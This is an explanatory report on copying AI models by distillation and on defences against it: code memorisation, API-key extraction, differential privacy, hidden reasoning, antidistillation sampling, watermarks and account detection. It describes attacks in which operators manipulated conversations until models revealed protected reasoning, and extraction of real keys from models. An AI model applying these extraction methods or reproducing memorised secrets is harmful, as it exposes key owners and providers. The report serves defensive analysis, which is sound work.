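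An exact match doesn't always mean that the model memorised the passage, because much Java code is predictable. Before fine-tuning, StarCoder2-15B could already complete 30% of the most repetitive passages in the new files, although the researchers had chosen files that were not in its original training data. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) names two further obstacles to measuring memorisation. Developers of code models rarely disclose their training data. Programmers can also write the same function in many ways, so comparing texts may not show whether a model memorised one version or learned the underlying idea.

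If a model reproduces licensed code, the harm comes from reuse, because a programmer who doesn't know where a suggestion came from may break the licence. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (2025) gives the example of source code from the game Quake, whose licence sets conditions on reuse. GitHub Copilot can check its suggestions against public code and block matches, but it may miss partial ones. StarCoder2's developers tried to avoid the problem by training only on permissively licensed code and code without a known licence. This isn't fully reliable either, because people often repost code under the wrong licence.

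In *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on code containing real API keys, the passwords that programs use to access online services. The code included 100 keys from each of five services. The researchers then compared how many keys an attacker could recover from the models' answers and from a substitute model trained on those answers.

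| Target | Average keys per 100, direct queries | Average keys per 100, best substitute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 28.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30.0 | 35.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 44.2 | 49.4 |

The substitute learned secrets from text alone, and made them somewhat easier to find. Fine-tuning on a small set of files full of keys probably makes a model memorize the keys far better than ordinary training would. Most of the strings that looked like keys were not real keys. Even for Google keys, the easiest type to identify, only about a quarter of the substitute's candidates were real.

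Zhao and colleagues also obtained keys from three deployed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and an OpenAI Codex model. They found all of these keys in public code on GitHub, and for ethical reasons didn't check whether any still worked. Repeating public keys is less serious than revealing private ones, but it still puts owners who haven't replaced their keys at risk.

### Do students inherit what their teachers memorised?

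Research on ordinary text suggests that a student model trained by distillation doesn't memorise most of the passages its teacher memorised, at least when the student learns from probabilities. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion parameters on a million web texts. They trained two models with 1.4 billion parameters on the same texts, a student by distillation and a baseline in the usual way. The teacher memorised 0.33% of the texts, the baseline 0.17% and the student 0.07%. Of the 1,955 texts that the teacher memorised and the baseline did not, the student memorised only 18.

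Students that learned from the teacher's written output, which is what a customer usually gets, inherited 2.7 times as many of the texts that only the teacher had memorised. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, found that translation models trained on a teacher's output memorised more than models of the same size trained on the original data. The increase was 3.4% for exact matches and 57% for translations that a model can produce from only part of the source sentence.

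A model thief's position differs from all of these. The thief chooses new prompts, whereas Borkar and colleagues' student trained on the same texts as its teacher. The substitute can probably learn a long random key only if the thief's prompts make the target write it out. Someone who copies a coding agent by giving it ordinary bugs to fix should therefore collect few secrets, but Zhao and colleagues' experiment shows what can happen when the prompts are designed to extract them. No one has yet measured how much the students of today's large coding agents inherit.

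### Keeping a firm's own code private

Customers of a coding service have the opposite problem, since they have to show the provider their code. *Privacy in Deep Learning* (Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues, 2020) notes that some cloud services don't explain what happens to customers' data after processing. Coding agents may also send the provider more than the question the user typed. Zhao and colleagues cite a user's allegation that the coding tool ZCode uploaded entire project histories without clear consent. A project's history can contain passwords that its programmers have since deleted. Customers' data may also go further than they expect. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude.

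A firm can avoid this exposure by building a local substitute from public programming problems, as Li and colleagues did, and then running it on private code without sending anything out. If the firm uses its own code as the queries, it exposes that code while building the substitute. An open model also keeps the code in-house without copying anyone's service, so the privacy argument for a substitute depends on the closed model being better at the firm's work.

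The local model can also leak private code if the firm fine-tunes it on that code. After Salerno and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder2-3B, it completed 4.9% of passages that occurred once in the new data and 63.1% of those that occurred more than three times. It could already complete about half of that 4.9% and two fifths of that 63.1% before fine-tuning. Small models learned more of the repeated passages than large ones, so a firm should guard even a small fine-tuned model as carefully as the code.

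### Can a provider limit leakage without limiting fidelity?

More detailed answers tend to improve both the copy and the attacks on training data. When Chen and colleagues' news service returned only labels, the copy's accuracy fell from 72% to 69% and the attribute attack's score fell from 84 to 78. More queries usually improve the copy too, but they don't always increase leakage. With five times as many news queries, the copy's accuracy rose from 72% to 76%, while the attack's score fell from 84 to 82. Queries from the same source as the training data produced the most accurate copy, at 80%, but the attack scored only 79. Chen and colleagues suspect that the service was less certain about unfamiliar texts, so its probabilities contained more incidental detail.

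Differential privacy separates the two more deliberately, by limiting how much any one training record can affect the result. Take two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in a single record. A randomised training method $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are, the less anyone can learn about one record. If $\delta$ is zero and an attacker starts with even odds on whether a record was in the data, the attacker can never justifiably be more than 73% certain from the result when $\varepsilon$ is 1, or 52% when it is 0.1. Developers usually achieve this guarantee by limiting each example's influence on every training step and adding random noise.

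The guarantee covers everything computed from the model, including a substitute trained on its answers, but it does not hide the model's overall function. If a provider trained a logistic regression this way, Tramèr and colleagues' equations would still recover its weights. The noise is added during training, so each answer still follows exactly from the finished weights.

Another method, PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), adds noise to the answers instead. The developer trains many models on separate slices of the data, has them vote on each input and adds noise to the vote. A student model then learns from the winning labels. The student is effectively a copy made from differentially private answers, so PATE shows that such copying works. The student becomes more accurate as the developer allows a larger total privacy loss, so only a tight limit on that loss would hinder a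 copier, and it would also make the answers worse for everyone else.

Chen and colleagues' experiment with noisy probabilities supports the same conclusion, although they didn't set the noise to meet a privacy guarantee. A moderate amount of noise left the copy's accuracy almost unchanged and slightly helped the attribute attack. Enough noise to lower the copy's accuracy to 69% also lowered the service's accuracy from 80% to 65%.

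Code raises a further difficulty because differential privacy protects one record at a time. If a password appears in 50 files and each file counts as a record, the guarantee for the password is up to 50 times weaker, as measured by $\varepsilon$. Code models also memorise repeated passages most.

### Charging users for the information they take

In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) describe a service that calculates the privacy loss each answer would have caused under PATE and makes users with unusually high totals do extra computation. The service returns the target model's normal answers, without noise, so it offers no differential privacy.

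The meter depends on how far the separate models agree. If class $i$ gets $n_i$ votes, the winning class $i^*$ gets $n_{i^*}$ and the noise has scale $\sigma$, the chance that noise changes the winner is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \ne i^*} \operatorname{erfc}\!\left(\frac{n_{i^*} - n_i}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where erfc is a standard function that falls quickly from 1 towards 0. With 250 models and $\sigma = 10$, a vote of 240 to 10 gives practically zero, and a vote of 130 to 120 gives about 0.24. Close votes cost more privacy because a few training records could have decided them.

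The service adds up the estimated privacy leakage from each user's queries and compares it with the expected total for an honest user who has sent the same number of queries. It converts the difference $x$ into a computing time that grows as $1.0075^x$, so each extra 100 units roughly doubles the time. Before receiving the answers, the user must solve a puzzle expected to take that long, by trying random strings until the hash of one begins with enough zeros. Each additional zero doubles the expected number of attempts, but the service can check a solution in one step.

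The table gives the results for CIFAR-10.

| User | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | 9,000 | 148 s | 182 s | 65.7% |
| Copier with similar photographs, using MixMatch | 8,000 | 132 s | 163 s | 91.7% |
| Copier with photographs of other things | 9,000 | 148 s | 6.6 hours | 64.0% |
| Copier with photographs of other things | 30,000 | 494 s | 24 hours | 87.8% |
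| Copier with generated images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

Across three data sets, honest users waited 3% to 23% longer. Copiers who used unrelated photographs waited 40 to 289 times as long, and those who used generated images waited 5 to 19 times as long. But the most successful copier, who used photographs similar to the training data, waited only 24% longer. The meter estimates how much the answers depend on individual training records, and a copier can learn the target's function from answers that depend very little on those records.

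Even the large multiples are a modest burden. A day of computing is little work for a valuable model, and an attacker can spread the puzzles over many machines. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the puzzle difficulty separately for each query to counter attackers who open many accounts, but they didn't test this.

Because the wait rises steeply with privacy cost, the defense could also slow down honest customers. On CIFAR-10, the unrelated photographs had a privacy cost only 18% higher than the honest user's, but the wait was 161 times as long. In the experiments, an honest user is someone whose images resemble the training data, so a real customer with unusual photographs could face the same puzzles as a thief.

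## What can a provider do against copying, and what does it cost honest users?

A provider can make copying slower and more expensive, but answers that help customers can usually also be used to train a substitute. Providers of the leading models report their best results from hiding the models' reasoning and closing the accounts of people who try to extract it. These measures also affect honest developers, who use extra tokens, have some requests wrongly blocked and see less of what their own agents are doing.

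### Returning less detail

The oldest defence is to return a label without scores. In the 2016 tests, equation solving then needed about 50 times as many queries. The defence hardly hinders imitation on simple tasks, where Krishna and colleagues' copies lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Withholding scores can also hurt honest customers, such as a clinic that uses them to decide which doubtful scans to send to a doctor.

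A provider can instead return false scores with the right label. If the target gives a photograph 0.70 for husky, 0.25 for wolf and 0.05 for cat, the service could swap the last two numbers. A substitute trained on the scores would then learn that huskies look more like cats than wolves. But a copier can ignore the scores and train on the labels, so false scores protect no better than withholding them. They also mislead customers who rely on them. Adding enough noise to change the labels is worse, because it harmed the service far more than the copy in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

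A language model's main product is text, so its provider has less to withhold. Restricting log probabilities and logit bias makes it harder to measure the model's hidden dimension, but anyone can still train another model on its answers. The model's reasoning is the most valuable thing the provider can still withhold.

### How much does hidden reasoning protect?

Many services show only a summary of a model's reasoning. To test how much this withholds from a copier, Anthropic trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the scores.

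In a similar test, OpenAI had one of its Astra-class models do programming and defensive security work, then trained two copies of a single base model on the results, one with reasoning summaries and one with the full reasoning. It then gave both copies a light round of reinforcement learning. The scores come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026).

| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
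|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (Anthropic) | – | 71.8% | 80.4% |
| ExploitBench (OpenAI) | before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench (OpenAI) | after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro (OpenAI) | before | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro (OpenAI) | after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

After reinforcement learning, the student trained on full reasoning still led the one trained on summaries. Its lead narrowed from 11.8 to 7.8 points on SEC-bench Pro but widened from 6.4 to 9.8 on ExploitBench. OpenAI's figures in the table are for students allowed to use about 520,000 tokens. With about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, scoring 18.0% against 13.6%, perhaps because the other student had learned to reason at length and reached the limit before finishing.

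Student models can still learn a lot from summaries. Anthropic's student scored 71.8% when trained with them, while the best student of an open teacher in the earlier comparison scored 62.2%, although Anthropic's student may have started from a stronger base model.

### Keeping the reasoning hidden

A model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, so Anthropic and OpenAI send that reasoning to the customer in encrypted form, and the customer returns it with the next request. In the campaign that OpenAI disrupted in September, the operators got around the encryption by manipulating conversations until the model reproduced its reasoning.

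OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, dated 20 November 2026, sets out the company's response, which has several layers:

- OpenAI trains its models to recognise and refuse attempts to extract their reasoning.
- Classifiers check each request and each answer. They also check the values that a model passes to outside tools, where reasoning could leak unnoticed.
- The API ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and drops the reasoning if an earlier message changes.
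- Older models with weaker protection can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones.

In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Six AI models generated the attacks, adapting them to the target's responses, and had access only to what an outside customer would see.

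The comparison changes both the model and the safeguards, so it can't show how much each contributed. People may also find approaches that the six attackers missed. Still, the improvement is large. On two days in July, OpenAI received 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users. If these requests had succeeded as often as the attacks in the tests, about 8,600 would have worked at the old rate and 32 at the new one.

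Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a similar check on the conversation history. The check applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on four slightly older models it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026. On several of these models, only the account that received the encrypted reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. Anthropic reported a 90% to 99% drop in the data distillers collect, but the company can measure only the extraction it recognises.

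These changes affect honest developers because they edit conversations too. An agent that works for hours has to shorten its history to stay within the model's limits, so developers often replace old messages with a summary or cut long tool results. On the protected models, such an edit now causes an error or discards later reasoning. The model may then have to redo that reasoning, which takes more tokens and time and can make the answer worse. Both companies offer tools that shorten a conversation without this loss, but developers may have to rebuild their software to use them.

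Classifiers also block some legitimate requests. Anthropic says its classifiers block fewer than 0.1% of them, while OpenAI's document gives no such figure, as 日本時事新聞 points out. Even at 0.1%, most blocked requests could be legitimate. If 100 of a million requests were extraction attempts, a classifier that caught all 100 would also block about 1,000 legitimate requests. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests that such safeguards block, so customers blocked by mistake pay without getting an answer. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a Claude Fable customer whose request looked like distillation got an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8 and a notice of the switch.

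O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to hiding the reasoning at all. He argues that users pay for these tokens and need them to notice when an autonomous agent is going wrong. He admits that reasoning isn't always a reliable account of what a model is doing, but it is often the first warning. A summary may leave out the step where an agent decided to ignore an instruction.

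### Answers that teach badly

A provider that wants to show its model's reasoning can try to make that reasoning poor training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing how the model picks its tokens. The provider doesn't know what student model a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. It also makes a copy of the proxy with the weights shifted slightly in the direction that most harms performance on a chosen task.

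At each step, the service compares the two. If the worsened proxy $\theta_P + \epsilon g$ finds a token $x$ likelier than the original proxy $\theta_P$ does, then training on that token should push a student in the harmful direction. The service measures this as

$$\hat{\Delta}(x) = \frac{\log p(x;\, \theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(x;\, \theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

and raises the token's probability accordingly:

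$$p'(x) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\log p(x;\, \theta_T)}{\tau} + \lambda \hat{\Delta}(x)\right)$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the teacher, $\tau$ the temperature and $\lambda$ the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the temperature is 1, and the values of $\lambda\hat{\Delta}$ are −1, 0.5 and 0. The new probabilities are about 0.27, 0.61 and 0.12, so the service is now most likely to output the second token, which was plausible but not the teacher's first choice.

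Savani and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with a 7B teacher and a 3B student from a different model family. The student ended up worse than if it had never trained on the teacher's output, while the teacher still scored 70%. Raising the temperature had the same effect only when the teacher's score fell to 20%. In a talk also titled *Antidistillation Sampling*, one of the researchers said that with the teacher scoring 80%, the defence lowered the student's score from 62% to about 45%.

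The reasoning can become very strange. In one example with the teacher at about 71%, the model responded to a question about a painter's sales with the word "fiber" over and over, then an apology that it was designed only to provide XML-RPC requests, and then the correct answer.

*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds the defence into the teacher. Its method, CALA, trains a small add-on that adjusts the teacher's logits, so the service doesn't have to run proxy models for every answer. The table compares the two methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the last two columns, the copier discarded the 20% of traces that a language model rated least natural.

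| Teacher's score | Student, antidistillation sampling | Student, CALA | Antidistillation sampling, filtered | CALA, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 90% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 59.6% | 56.4% |
| about 84% | 55.7% | 50.8% | 56.7% | 54.0% |
| about 79% | 50.4% | 47.3% | 50.0% | 51.8% |
| about 65% | 38.6% | 34.2% | 41.3% | 44.6% |

Between the first row and the last, the teacher's accuracy falls by about 25 points and the students' by 21 or 22. Strengthening the defence therefore reduces accuracy slightly more for honest users than for the copier, even before any filtering. Antidistillation sampling also more than tripled the time to generate a batch of answers and almost doubled peak memory use, while CALA added 22% to the time and hardly any memory. In a blind check of 50 traces from each method, the reasoning was fully valid in 36 traces from CALA and 31 from antidistillation sampling,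 a difference that could be due to chance.

Other researchers leave the teacher model unchanged and edit its reasoning after it is generated. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a student with 3 billion parameters scored 57.7% on GSM8K after training on the original traces, 8.6% after training on rewritten ones and 5.2% after training on answers alone. Rewriting therefore protected the teacher nearly as well as hiding the reasoning, and customers could still read a version of it. Part of the drop may have occurred because students stopped working through problems step by step.

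How much a reader loses depends on how the provider edits the reasoning trace. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) aims to keep the content intact for human readers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, 2026) removes influential steps whose content the trace repeats elsewhere, because visible damage lets copiers filter out the altered traces. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) reports that an earlier method, DOGe, preserved the teacher's reasoning ability but lowered student performance by only 4.38%.

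These defences are harder to apply to coding agents. A service can garble an explanation and still give the right number at the end, but an agent's commands and edits have to work when the computer runs them.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. An honest customer under suspicion would get worse answers without being told, and a subtle change to code can introduce a bug.

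### Watermarks: proof after the fact

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. It doesn't stop copying, but the provider can later look for the pattern in a suspected copy. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely studied version. Before generating each token, the service applies a secret rule to the preceding text to divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" tokens, then adds a small bias to the logits of the green ones.

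Anyone who knows the rule can count the green tokens in a text. If a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green each time, unmarked text of $T$ tokens should contain about $\gamma T$ of them. The test statistic measures how far the actual count $G$ exceeds that, in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the bias is 2. If a green and a red token would otherwise be equally likely, the service picks the green one 88% of the time. A text with 200 such choices has about 176 green tokens instead of 100. This gives a *z* of 10.7, which is practically impossible by chance.

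Code is harder to watermark this way because its syntax determines many of the tokens. After `for i in range`, a Python program almost always continues with an opening bracket. If the bracket is red and has a probability of 0.999, a bias of 2 still leaves it above 0.99, and a bias large enough to displace it would break the program. If 160 of the 200 tokens are forced, only about 115 will be green. The *z*-score is then 2.1, which about one in 60 unmarked programs would reach by chance.

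*Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) deals with this by both adding the bias and counting green tokens only where the model is unsure what comes next. In the example, that leaves 35 green tokens out of 40 and raises *z* to 4.7. The detector needs to run a language model to find those positions.

A provider can also mark code by choosing between equivalent ways of writing it. In Python, for example, `range(0, n)` and `range(n)` produce the same numbers. Suppose ordinary programmers write the longer form 5% of the time, and a suspect model writes it in 40 of 100 loops. The same formula gives a *z* of 16. Li, Wang and two colleagues built a watermark of this kind in 2023. They could check a suspect model through queries alone, and found that the mark carried over to imitation models without making the code less useful. But software that standardizes code style can weaken such marks, and programmers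 who care about style may dislike having those choices made for them.

Token-bias watermarks can also survive distillation, because a student learns the teacher's preference for certain tokens in certain contexts. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues detected training on marked text with a chance of error below 1 in 100,000, even when only 5% of the training text carried the mark. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that students could learn to produce marked text themselves but lost the mark when trained further on ordinary text, which is a serious weakness against a company that trains its models in many stages.

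A surviving mark also doesn't show how the developer got the marked text, which may have come from the web and not from queries.

### Detecting copiers by their queries and accounts

A provider can try to detect copying while it is still going on. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2019) proposed an early detector in *PRADA*. For each new image a customer sends, it measures the distance to the nearest earlier image that got the same label. For ordinary customers, these distances roughly follow a bell curve, whereas images made by altering earlier ones in fixed steps, as in the attack by Papernot and colleagues, produce a different distribution. PRADA detected every earlier extraction attack they tested, without false alarms. It works less well when a copier sends ordinary photographs, because their distances resemble those of ordinary customers' images.

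Providers now look for patterns across groups of accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and supply complete reasoning. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. Other signs are repetitive structure, a narrow focus on skills that are valuable for training, and shared payment methods. The American agencies' advisory also lists new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and subscriptions with unusually heavy use for their price.

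These methods have led to many account closures. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). 许 writes that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of the first attempt. Neither report gives the number of accounts that belonged to honest users.

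Honest research can look like copying. A university group testing a model on 50,000 benchmark questions also sends many requests with the same structure, often from a new account. Distillers often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, so Anthropic has tightened its checks on them. Providers also share technical signs of distillation with each other, so a wrongly flagged customer could have trouble with several companies at once.

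Detection costs the provider money too, since distillers are paying customers. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic. It urges other providers to adopt similar defences, because otherwise distillers can switch to a less protected model.

### What the law protects

Breach of contract is a provider's most direct legal basis for acting against copying. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treated the distillation they had found as a breach of their terms of service. A provider can close the account and might sue for damages, but the terms bind only those who agreed to them, and someone who gets the model's output from a reseller or the web may not have agreed. American companies would also find it hard to enforce a judgment in China.

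OpenAI widened the restrictions in its terms on 20 November. Customers may not use its models or their output to build a substitute for those models, whether by producing training data, grading answers or selecting data. The ban also applies to work done for someone else. The terms now explicitly forbid extracting protected reasoning. Anyone who resells direct access to the models needs OpenAI's approval.

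Copyright offers providers little help in the United States. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a work needs a human author, so text that a model writes by itself has no copyright. If a customer's contribution is creative enough to qualify, the customer would normally hold the rights. OpenAI's terms also assign any rights it has in an output to the customer.

Trade-secret law may fit better, at least for hidden reasoning. US federal law protects valuable information if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A provider can hardly call the answers it sells secret, but it encrypts the reasoning and forbids customers to extract it. The law permits reverse engineering but prohibits misrepresentation, so a court might treat a customer who studies ordinary answers differently from a company that opens thousands of accounts under false names. In *Compulife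 v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that collecting public insurance quotes on a large scale could amount to stealing the secret database behind them. It is uncertain how far that ruling extends to language models.

By autumn 2026, the US government had mostly issued warnings and recommendations. The September advisory imposes no duties on companies. In October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a bill that would have the standards agency NIST write guidance. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass another bill, H.R. 8283. It also calls for the government to put the Chinese companies involved on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. OpenAI supports legislation to identify and punish foreign actors who extract capabilities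 from American models. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that companies' own defences are necessary but insufficient, and that export controls on chips would help because large-scale distillation takes a lot of computing power.

### The case against strict limits

Broader restrictions affect more legitimate work. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes distillation as standard practice and distilling from closed models as a long-standing grey area. The research institute Ai2 trained its open Olmo models partly on output from closed ones. NVIDIA trained its latest Nemotron models largely on output from Chinese open models. Strict enforcement would hurt groups like Ai2 more than large companies, which can produce training data with their own models.

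Defenses against copying also limit auditors. Finlayson and colleagues' test for a changed model needs log probabilities, and Bruckner had to exclude models that always reason. If a provider can quietly alter its answers to people it suspects of copying, an auditor who sends thousands of test questions can't be sure of getting the same answers as ordinary customers.

A company with a leading model can also limit competition by forbidding its customers to use it to build a rival. *distilling the arguments down* compares the AI companies' complaints about distillation with those of authors and publishers, who object that the same companies used their work without permission to build competing products. The comparison weakens the moral case against distillation, though it doesn't excuse fraud.

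Providers argue that a copied model can have the original's abilities without its safeguards, which matters most in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. This risk is a good reason to protect hidden reasoning and close fraudulent accounts, but a weaker one for OpenAI's ban on using ordinary answers to grade or select data for a competing model, because the ban also covers a small company that pays openly and works on something harmless.
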